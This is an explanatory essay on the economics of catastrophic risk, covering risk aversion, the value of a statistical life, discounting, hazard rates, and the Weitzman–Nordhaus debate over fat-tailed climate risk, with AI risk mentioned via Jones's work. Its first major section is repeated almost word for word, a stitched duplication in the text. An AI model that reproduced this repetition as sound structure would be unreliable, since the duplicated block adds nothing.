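# The economics of catastrophic risk, and why commentary on AI seldom uses it

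## How do economists put a price on a small chance of disaster?

The economics of catastrophic risk is the study of how much people, companies and governments should give up to make rare, very large losses less likely. It usually covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and, in recent years, advanced artificial intelligence. Economists call a small chance of a very large loss "tail risk". The name refers to the tails of the curve that plots how likely each outcome is, which represent the outcomes furthest from the expected one.

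Global disasters are too rare to price from many past cases, so economists extrapolate from smaller risks, such as those people insure against or accept in exchange for higher wages. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how large a risk can be before this extrapolation fails.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and faces a 1% chance that its spending will fall by 90%, to $5,000. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The household's expected loss is therefore 1% of $45,000, or $450, which is 0.9% of its spending. An insurer with thousands of such customers could break even by charging each of them $450 if their losses were independent.

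Most households would pay more than that, because the money lost in a bad year would have bought food and rent, while the premium paid in a good year means giving up something more like a weekend away. Economists express this with a utility function, u(c), which gives the welfare a person gets from consumption c. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those welfare levels, and the standard theory assumes that people choose the option with the highest expected utility. An individual can buy insurance because other people escape the loss. A disaster that strikes everyone at once leaves nobody to pay the claims, so a society's equivalent of a premium is mitigation, meaning spending or effort that lowers the probability of the disaster.

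The most common utility function has the name constant relative risk aversion. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it this way:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before at γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2 and a sixteenth as much at γ = 4. At γ = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and expected utility reduces to expected value.

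With normal consumption equal to 1, the disaster leaves the household with 0.1. The constant ū is the same in every outcome and cancels out, so at γ = 2 we can use u(c) = −1/c.

- Utility in a normal year is −1/1 = −1, and in the disaster it is −1/0.1 = −10.
- Expected utility is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09.
- A certain level of consumption gives the same utility when −1/c = −1.09, so c = 1/1.09 = 0.917.
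- The household would therefore accept a sure loss of 1 − 0.917, or about 8.3% of its consumption, to be rid of the risk.

That sure loss, about $4,100 a year, is its willingness to pay, the most a person or a society would give up to get a benefit or avoid a risk. It is nine times the expected loss. Other values of γ give very different amounts for the same gamble.

| γ | Worth of an extra dollar after the 90% loss, compared with before | Sure loss the household would accept |
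|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 2.3% |
| 2 | 100 times | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 29% |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 55% |

The odds and the size of the loss are the same in every row. A reader who finds it absurd to give up 55% of income to escape a 1% risk has reason to doubt either that γ is as high as 4 or that one formula can cover both a bad year and destitution. The example also makes the analysis easier by supplying the probability and capping the loss at 90%. When the distribution has a fat tail, so that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, the worst cases can weigh heavily in the calculation, as Weitzman (2011) argued about global warming in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

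Risk aversion also limits how much wealth can add to utility. When γ is above 1, utility cannot rise past a ceiling, ū, however much consumption grows. Economists call this bounded utility. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and average American consumption at 1. For γ = 2, he then needs a ceiling of 7 to match the value that Americans put on their lives. Utility today is 7 − 1 = 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. On these numbers, infinite wealth would add a sixth of the utility an average American already has.

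The same numbers give an implausible result when consumption falls. At a tenth of present American consumption, the formula gives 7 − 10 = −3, which would make life worse than death. Yet Jones notes that people in the least developed countries live on about a fiftieth of the American level, and they plainly want to go on living. So the formula is less trustworthy for a collapse in living standards than for a rise.

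### The value of a statistical life

To put a price on a disaster that kills people, economists need a value for deaths, which they estimate from the money people trade for small changes in their own risk of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million, the amount they would pay per expected death prevented, is called the value of a statistical life (VSL).

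Economists seldom have to rely on such questions alone. They also look at what people pay for smoke detectors and safer cars, and above all at wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death and pays $1,400 more than similar work without that risk, workers who take it are accepting a tradeoff that implies a VSL of $14 million. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* traces the official consensus largely to wage studies of this kind, which the economist W. Kip Viscusi pioneered. The review behind EPA's guidance covered 26 studies, of which 21 used wages and five asked people directly.

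Academic work, including Jones, still commonly uses $10 million, but official values have moved higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, sets $14.2 million for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the whole increase comes from higher prices and higher real incomes. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. This threefold range roughly reflects how much the studies disagree. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.7 million in the more recent figure that Fortune (2026) reports.

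Economists use these values in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with the value people place on its effects, both measured in money. A rule passes the test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, regardless of who gains or pays, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers. The EPA lists the test's failure to account for who gains and who loses as a reason to supplement it with other information.

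The VSL applies to small changes in the risk of death. It is not a price at which somebody may be killed, or the amount a family or a government would spend to rescue a particular person from certain death. EPA stresses that its rules typically change a person's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000. For changes that small, the value can be found by simple multiplication. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth $10,000 to the person who bears it. The same calculation for a 50% risk gives $5 million, which few people have. People can pay only a limited amount to avoid a risk, but there may be no sum for which they would accept certain death. Multiplying the official VSL by the size of the risk is therefore not enough to value large risks of death, including the risk of human extinction.

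In January 2026 EPA stopped using the method for fine particles and ozone, the two air pollutants that had accounted for most of its measured benefits. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), EPA reasoned that money values for avoided illness and death had implied more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency would drop them while it considered other techniques, but would still count tons of emissions. *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Mother Jones, lists later rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products that take the same approach.

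Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and probability distributions for its health estimates for decades. They add that EPA still counts compliance costs in dollars, though those are uncertain too; its analysis of the January rule spent six lines on that uncertainty. Their second point seems to me stronger, and it applies well beyond air pollution. Leaving out a benefit because its size is uncertain in effect counts it as zero, which is rarely the best estimate.

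## How do economists put a price on a small chance of disaster?

The economics of catastrophic risk is the study of how much people, companies and governments should give up to make rare, very large losses less likely. Its usual subjects are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and extreme climate change, and in recent years advanced artificial intelligence. Economists call a small chance of a very large loss tail risk, because such losses lie at the far end, or tail, of the curve that plots how likely each outcome is.

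Economists estimate the price of a small chance of global disaster by extrapolating from smaller risks, such as the ones people insure against or accept in exchange for higher wages. They do this because there are too few global disasters to learn from directly. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how large a risk can be before this extrapolation becomes unreliable.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

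A household that spends $50,000 a year might face a 1% chance of losing 90% of it, which would leave $5,000. Its expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is 1% of $45,000, or $450, which is 0.9% of its annual spending. An insurer with thousands of such customers could break even by charging each of them $450, provided their losses were independent.

Most households would pay more for insurance than their expected loss, because a loss in a bad year takes money they need for food and rent, while the premium in a good year takes money they would have spent on something like a weekend away. Economists express this with a utility function, u(c), which gives the welfare a person gets from consumption c. Expected utility is the average of those welfare levels, weighted by probability, and the standard theory assumes that people choose the option with the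 highest expected utility. An individual can buy insurance because other people escape the loss. If a disaster strikes everyone at once, nobody is left to pay the claims, so a society's "premium" has to go toward mitigation, meaning spending or effort that lowers the probability of the disaster.

The most common utility function has the name constant relative risk aversion. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it this way:

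u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The number γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before at γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2 and a sixteenth as much at γ = 4. At γ = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and expected utility reduces to expected value.

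We can set the household's normal consumption to 1, so the disaster leaves 0.1. The constant ū is the same in every outcome and cancels out, so at γ = 2 we can use u(c) = −1/c.

- Utility in a normal year is −1/1 = −1, and in the disaster it is −1/0.1 = −10.
- Expected utility is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09.
- A certain level of consumption gives the same utility when −1/c = −1.09, so c = 1/1.09 = 0.917.
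- The household would therefore accept a sure loss of 1 − 0.917, or about 8.3% of its consumption, to be rid of the risk.

That sure loss is its willingness to pay, the most a person or a society would give up to get a benefit or avoid a risk. It is about $4,100 a year, nine times the expected loss. Other values of γ give very different amounts for the same gamble.

| γ | Worth of an extra dollar after the 90% loss, compared with before | Sure loss the household would accept |
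|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 2.3% |
| 2 | 100 times | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 29% |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 55% |

The odds and the size of the loss are the same in every row. A reader who finds it absurd to give up 55% of income to escape a 1% risk has grounds to doubt either that γ is as high as 4 or that one formula can cover both a bad year and destitution. The example also makes the analysis easier by supplying the probability and capping the loss at 90%. If the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme, the worst cases can weigh heavily in the calculation. Weitzman (2011) made this argument about global warming in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

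Risk aversion also limits how much utility wealth can add. When γ is above 1, utility cannot rise past a ceiling, ū, however much people consume. Economists call this bounded utility. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and average American consumption at 1. For γ = 2, he then needs a ceiling of 7 to match the value that Americans put on their lives. Utility today is 7 − 1 = 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. On these numbers, further wealth could add at most a sixth of the utility that an average American already has.

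The same numbers give implausible results when consumption falls. At a tenth of present American consumption, the formula gives 7 − 10 = −3, which means a life worse than death. But Jones notes that people in the least developed countries live on about a fiftieth of the American level, and they plainly want to go on living. So the formula is less trustworthy for a collapse in living standards than for a rise.

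### The value of a statistical life

To price a disaster that kills people, economists need a price for deaths, which they estimate from the money people trade for small changes in their own risk of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million per expected death is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

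Besides asking hypothetical questions, economists look at what people pay for smoke detectors and safer cars, and above all at wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death and pays $1,400 more than similar work without that danger, the workers who take it reveal a VSL of $14 million. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* traces the official consensus largely to wage studies of this kind, which the economist W. Kip Viscusi pioneered. The review behind EPA's guidance covered 26 studies, 21 on wages and five that asked people directly.

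Academic work, including Jones, still commonly uses $10 million, but official values have moved higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, sets $14.2 million for 2025. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the whole increase comes from higher prices and real incomes. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. This threefold range suggests how unsettled the evidence is. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.7 million in the more recent figure that Fortune (2026) reports.

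Economists use these values in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with what its effects are worth to people, both in money. A rule passes the test if total benefits exceed total costs, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers. The test doesn't account for who gains and who loses, which EPA lists as a reason to supplement it with other information.

The VSL reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. It is not a price at which somebody may be killed, or the amount a family or government would spend to rescue a particular person from certain death. EPA stresses that its rules typically change a person's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000. For changes that small, multiplying the VSL by the change in risk works. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth $10,000 to the person who bears it. The same calculation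 values removing a 50% risk at $5 million, which is more than most people have. There may also be no amount of money that would persuade a person to accept certain death. Valuing large risks of death, including the risk of human extinction, therefore requires more than multiplying the risk by the official VSL.

In January 2026 EPA stopped using the method for fine particles and ozone, the two air pollutants that had accounted for most of the measured benefits of federal regulation. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), EPA reasoned that money values for avoided illness and death had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, so it would drop them while it considered other techniques, but keep counting emissions. *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Mother Jones, lists later rules on vehicles, power plants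 and wood products that follow the same approach.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and probability distributions for its health estimates for decades. They add that compliance costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still counts them in dollars; its analysis of the January rule has six lines on cost uncertainty. The point about costs is harder to answer and applies well beyond air pollution. Leaving out a benefit because its size is uncertain in effect counts it as zero, which is rarely the best estimate.

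### Discounting

Mitigation costs money now, while the disaster it prevents may be decades away. To compare the two, economists apply a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the weight of future benefits and losses. A loss of L in t years has a present value of L / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example in which a cost of $200 million next year counts as $187 million today at a 7% rate.

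The choice of discount rate hardly matters over one year, but over a century it can determine the result of an analysis. A loss of $1 billion in 100 years has a present value of $138 million at 2%, $52 million at 3% and a little over $1 million at 7%.

Discounting also reduces the value of future years of life. Kearsley puts the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old American at 40.7 years, which falls to 23.1 years when discounted at 3% and 13.7 at 7%. The health department partly offsets this effect by raising its VSL by about 1.1% a year, because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. It therefore values a death that a rule prevents in 2035 at $15.6 million, which is worth about $12 million in 2026 when discounted at 3%.

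Where should the rate come from? One school reads it off market interest rates. Another builds it from ethical and economic parts, with a formula that bears the name of the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ (rho) is pure impatience, the lower weight given to welfare merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The risk aversion from before, γ, also matters here because an extra dollar will mean less to our grandchildren if they are richer than we are. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the British government's values as 1.5% for impatience, 1.0 for γ and 2% for growth, which produce a discount rate of 3.5%. Setting γ at 2 would raise the rate to 5.5%.

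So a high γ raises the price of a disaster but also lowers the weight given to the future in which it would occur. The second effect depends on continued growth. If consumption instead fell by 2% a year, the British formula would give a discount rate of −0.5%, and later losses would count for more than present ones. Using a steady discount rate means assuming that the disaster does not happen.

American policy on the discount rate has changed twice in three years. The 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, used 3% and 7%. The overview article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that the 2023 revision cut the central rate to 2% and replaced the 7% rate with a different way of accounting for lost investment. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) revoked the revision and brought back the 2003 text. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government,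 thought its proposed rate of 1.7% was falsely precise and suggested about 3%, with a lower value of 2% and an upper value of 4% or 5%.

### Hazard rates

For a risk that persists from year to year, economists use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the rate, δ (delta), is 1% a year for 40 years. The chance of avoiding disaster throughout is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so the total risk is about 33%. It is less than 40% because each year's 1% applies only if no disaster has happened in the years before.

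The general formula adds up the yearly rates into a cumulative hazard, H, and turns the sum into a probability:

probability of disaster = 1 − e^(−H)

If the annual hazard rate δ is constant over T years, the cumulative hazard H is δT. A rate of 1% over 40 years gives an H of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the rate changes, H is the sum of the annual rates, so 20 years at 1% followed by 200 years at 0.1% also gives an H of 0.4 and a 33% risk. When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to it, so an H of 0.05 means a risk of 4.9%. As H grows, the probability approaches 100%, reaching 86% at an H of 2. The formula can also convert a risk over a century into an annual rate. A 10% risk over 100 years corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.105% a year, or roughly 1 in 950.

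Welfare in year t counts only if people are alive to enjoy it, so a constant hazard δ lowers its expected weight from e^(−ρt) to e^(−(ρ+δ)t), just as greater impatience would. But people can reduce δ, and every reduction raises the expected value of all later years.

The 1% a year over 40 years comes from Jones's work on AI. He calls the rate made up and uses it only to show how the trade-off works. He poses the problem because AI might raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and might also endanger humanity more than nuclear weapons do. In his view the two possibilities go together, because the systems powerful enough to transform the economy are the ones most likely to be dangerous. A commentator who forecasts very fast growth from AI therefore also raises the question of disaster, and economists already have standard methods for weighing that growth against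 the risk.

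## Why can an unlikely disaster decide a whole climate calculation?

The household in the insurance example knew its odds and the most it could lose, but nobody knows either number for extreme global warming. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this ignorance can matter more than the choice of discount rate, which climate economists were debating at the time. He also argued that it can make the result of a cost-benefit analysis depend on the least likely outcomes.

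### Two curves that agree about ordinary warming

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude values well above that range. In his 2011 article Weitzman fitted two curves to the upper half of the distribution, a normal curve, which has a thin tail, and a power law, which has a fat tail. Under both, climate sensitivity has a 50% chance of being at least 3°C and a 15% chance of being at least 4.5°C.

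Weitzman's lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), give the formulas for both curves. The normal curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4473. Under the power law, the chance that climate sensitivity is S or more works out to 13.05 × S^(−2.97). The table below shows values recomputed from both formulas.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Power law | Normal curve | Power law's chance as a multiple of the normal curve's |
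|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 6°C | 6.4% | 1.9% | 3 |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% | 100 |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million | 21,000 |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion | over 30 million |

Weitzman's table mistakenly lists 0.003 for the normal curve at 8°C, in both the slides and the article. The formula gives about 0.0003.

Under the power law, doubling the temperature divides the probability of exceeding it by about eight, whatever the starting temperature. Under the normal curve, each further degree cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. Measurements can hardly settle which curve is right, because the two differ mainly where there is almost no evidence. Weitzman called his own curve-fitting little more than conjecture, but he did find a hint in favor of the power law in the 22 studies that the IPCC had cited. Each study estimated the level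 that climate sensitivity had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median estimate was 6.4°C. The power law puts that level at 6.5°C and the normal curve at 5.4°C.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, so a 15% chance of 4.5°C or more now looks high. A lower starting probability would shrink the numbers in both columns, but the gap between them would still widen with every degree.

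In the slides Weitzman also roughly estimated what it is worth to avoid warming of 10°C or more under each curve. He took the value of a statistical life to be about 200 years of income and treated warming of 10°C as the death of everyone. If greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, against 280 before the industrial revolution, the power law gives a 3.2% chance of such warming, and avoiding that risk is worth 6.4 years of income per person. Under the normal curve, avoiding it is worth 0.16 years of income, or about two months. Weitzman warned that the method overstates the value, since the harm lies centuries away, and also understates it, since the end of humanity is worse than the death of one person.

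Someone who could not choose between the curves might give each a 50% chance of being right. The chance of 10°C or more would then be 0.7%, half the fat-tailed figure and about 10,000 times the thin-tailed one. So even a small chance that the fat-tailed curve is right makes the combined tail fairly fat.

### How an unknown spread leads to an unlimited loss

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, had already turned this intuition into a theorem. His model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting all the damage from climate change. He asks how much people today would pay to give the future one more sure unit of consumption:

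price = β × E[C^(−γ)]

Here β (beta) is the weight of future welfare relative to present welfare, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures. As before, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so the price rises when ruin becomes more likely. Weitzman uses this price as a stand-in for every welfare calculation about the future.

Start with a risk whose shape we know. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal curve with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation s, which I will call the spread. The price is then finite:

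price = β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

The equivalent yearly interest rate is the Ramsey formula with one more term, r = ρ + γg − γ²s²/2, where s is now the spread of yearly growth. The added term means that known risk lowers the discount rate somewhat. Most applied work makes no further adjustment for risk.

Now suppose nobody knows the spread, s. An analyst has to infer it from n observations, which one can think of as scientific studies, and a prior belief about how large it might be. Weitzman gives large spreads a prior weight that shrinks as s^(−k), where k measures the strength of prior knowledge. After n observations, the weight on a very large spread shrinks as s^(−(n+k)). A forecast has to average over every spread that remains possible, just as the undecided reader averaged over two curves. When the underlying curve is normal, the averaged forecast is a Student-t distribution, which looks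 almost the same as the normal curve in the middle but has a power-law tail.

The probability of a large spread s falls as a power of s, but under constant relative risk aversion the price that goes with it rises exponentially, which eventually outweighs the fall in probability. In an example with made-up numbers, γ is 2, β is 1 and μ is zero, so the price for a known spread is e^(2s²), and n + k is 10. Even a spread of 1 means that a draw one standard deviation below the average leaves 37% of today's consumption.

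| Spread s | Price if s were known | Weight on s, relative to s = 1 | Price × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2,981 | 1/1,024 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 66 million | 1/59,049 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 79 trillion | 1/1,048,576 | 75 million |

The products in the last column shrink at first and then grow without limit, so their sum does too. More evidence only delays this growth. If n + k were 100, the product would stay below 1 for spreads between about 1 and 11, then grow without limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It holds for any finite amount of data and any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. When γ is greater than 1, a society following the formula would give up everything it has to escape the uncertainty.

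### A cap makes the answer finite

The example also shows where the infinity comes from. With a spread of 11, a draw one standard deviation below the average leaves about a 60,000th of today's consumption, and nobody could live on that. Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, D, below which people die and utility is zero. He needed some way to choose it, and he borrowed from the value of a statistical life. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. For γ above 1, the floor follows from it:

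D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

Ordinary estimates of λ for one person are about 100 times yearly consumption. If γ is 2, the floor is then about 1% of present consumption. A civilisation is presumably worth more than the people alive in it at one moment, and Weitzman tried a λ of 1,000, which lowers the floor to 0.1%.

He then gave an example in which the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. When γ is 2, the utility function is 1/D − 1/c, and 1/D is 1,001.

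- Utility today is 1,001 − 1 = 1,000, and the catastrophe has a utility of 0.
- Expected utility with the risk is 0.995 × 1,000 = 995.
- A sure level of consumption gives the same utility when 1,001 − 1/c = 995, so 1/c = 6 and c = 0.167.
- Society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk.

The probability in this example is modest and fixed, and the result is finite. It still depends heavily on λ.

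| λ, the value of survival in years of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman's 83% involves no discounting. If the catastrophe lies 200 years away and future welfare is discounted at 1.5% a year, the British government's figure for impatience, the same formula gives about 20%. The discount rate therefore still matters a great deal at any given cap, and his suggestion that the debate about discounting may be secondary goes too far for practical purposes. He conceded that for a given λ a disaster far enough in the future becomes negligible, although a high enough λ makes a disaster at any given date dominate the calculation.

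If the cap, λ, is fixed, enough data would bring the calculation to its true value. This is roughly what happens with everyday risks, where an analyst can cut off the far tail and lose little accuracy. If the data are fixed, a higher λ always raises the answer. Critics focused on the theorem's infinite result, which Weitzman later called a side show. He argued that adding a floor or cutting off the curve removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on exactly how this is done.

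### What standard damage functions do with extreme warming

Economists usually study climate policy with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that join economic growth to a simple climate. The best known is DICE, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. A damage function in such a model turns warming into lost output. The version of DICE that Weitzman examined loses this share of output at a warming of T degrees:

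loss = aT² / (1 + aT²), with a = 0.002388

One damage function used in climate-economic models puts the loss of output at 1% for 2°C of warming, 4% for 4°C and 19% for 10°C. The loss reaches half of output only at about 20°C. Even a 19% loss looks mild because the models also assume growth. At 2% a year, output in 200 years is 55 times today's. Warming of 10°C reduces that to 44 times, which is equivalent to lowering the growth rate from 2% to 1.9%.

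For comparison, Weitzman cites a 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber on the limits of human heat tolerance. The body can't shed heat once the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, passes 35°C. The highest wet-bulb temperature on Earth at the time was about 30°C. With average warming of 11 to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, spending about six hours outdoors would be fatal. Weitzman adds that DICE's formula was meant only for low temperatures, and that nobody knows the right one for high temperatures.

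A fat tail can have little effect under a mild damage function and an enormous one under a function that nearly matches it at 10°C. For the two curves in the first table, with γ at 2 and a doubling of carbon dioxide, the DICE formula gives a small effect. Switching from the normal curve to the power law adds only a little over 1% of consumption to the sure loss that society would accept. Weitzman preferred a formula that multiplies output by e^(−aT²). At 10°C it gives a loss of 21% instead of 19%, and a modeller could hardly tell the two formulas apart from data. But with Weitzman's formula the expected loss is infinite under the power law, while it stays small under the normal curve.

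Modelers must also decide whether wealth can make up for heat. DICE multiplies output by a damage factor, which suits harms such as more expensive food and higher bills for air conditioning. If warming mainly destroys things that money cannot easily replace, such as health or biodiversity, it makes more sense to subtract the harm from utility separately. In 2008, Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson made an equivalent change to DICE, and the optimal cuts in emissions became considerably deeper, even with no uncertainty about temperature.

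These choices affect policy. The analysis Weitzman called standard typically let carbon dioxide approach 700 ppm. Ice cores show that before modern times, it had not gone above 300 ppm in 800,000 years.

### Nordhaus on the conditions the theorem needs

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) illustrates the theorem with building codes. Planners might ban construction within 100 metres of a fault because of earthquakes likely to strike once in a century, then redo the analysis for the once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake and the once-in-ten-thousand. Usually the recommended distance levels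 off. In the case the dismal theorem describes, it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without limit. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance.

An unlikely disaster can decide the whole calculation only if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks no society values things this way. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The formula recommends paying even if the probability is 1 in 10 to the power of 1,000,000. The example refutes the uncapped formula, but the cap solves the problem. At a λ of 1,000, removing a 1-in-10-billion risk of extinction is worth a ten-millionth of consumption, which is far less than $10 trillion. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied instead that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in all his own models. If it gives absurd results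 in extreme cases, Weitzman argued, then Nordhaus's results also depend on a function that nobody can trust in those cases.

The tail must also be fat enough, given the degree of risk aversion. Nordhaus checked this against ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by 15% or more in 11% of the periods and by more than half in 1.1%, mostly because of wars and commodity prices. He doubts that climate change could do more economic damage than world war and genocide have done. The chance of a decline shrank with its size, roughly following a power law with an exponent of 4.2. He argues that even with an exponent of 3, risk aversion, γ, would have to be at least 4 for the expected value of an extra unit of consumption to become infinite.

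That threshold of 4 looks too high by one. His chart measures cumulative probabilities, and with a cumulative exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra unit is already infinite at γ = 3. Four is the threshold for expected utility itself. For collapses of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which puts the two thresholds at 2.4 and 3.4. Weitzman's γ of 2 is still below both, though not by much.

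History may also be a poor guide to the risk of a global disaster. A country whose output halves can buy food from the rest of the world and send refugees there, but the whole planet could do neither. The theorem is about disasters that are missing from the historical record, so their absence from it is weak evidence of how likely they are. Nordhaus assumes a fat tail for the level of consumption, whereas Weitzman assumes one for its logarithm. Weitzman's assumption makes each further tenfold fall in consumption only a little less likely than the one before. Nordhaus is right that this is an extra assumption, and Weitzman's result depends on it.

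### A limit on climate sensitivity

If physics rules out warming above some temperature, the tail ends there. Nordhaus looked for that limit in the Vostok ice core from Antarctica, which records carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, partly because warming releases carbon dioxide. A simple regression therefore exaggerates the effect of the gas on temperature, so its estimate of about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide is useful as an upper bound. Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C, and he cites work by Christopher Costello and colleagues showing that such a bound removes the infinity.

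A temperature limit removes much less of the practical problem. In the first table, the power law gives a 1.4% chance of 10°C or more and a 0.8% chance of 12°C or more. A cut at 12°C therefore still leaves a 0.6% chance of warming between 10°C and 12°C, almost 9,000 times the chance the normal curve gives for everything above 10°C. Weitzman's main reply was that the temperature limit doesn't matter, because the harm at high temperatures is so uncertain that the possible loss of welfare has no meaningful limit short of the value of civilisation.

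The two also disagreed about the evidence for high climate sensitivity. In 2009 Weitzman averaged the 5% levels of the 22 studies, which came to 7°C, and then allowed for feedbacks that most climate models leave out, such as methane from thawing permafrost. Extra feedbacks raise high values more than central ones because climate sensitivity is 1.2 / (1 − g), where g is the total strength of the feedbacks. One study suggested adding 0.067 to g, which raises a central value of 3°C to 3.6°C, 7°C to 11.5°C, and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance that it would cause more than 20°C.

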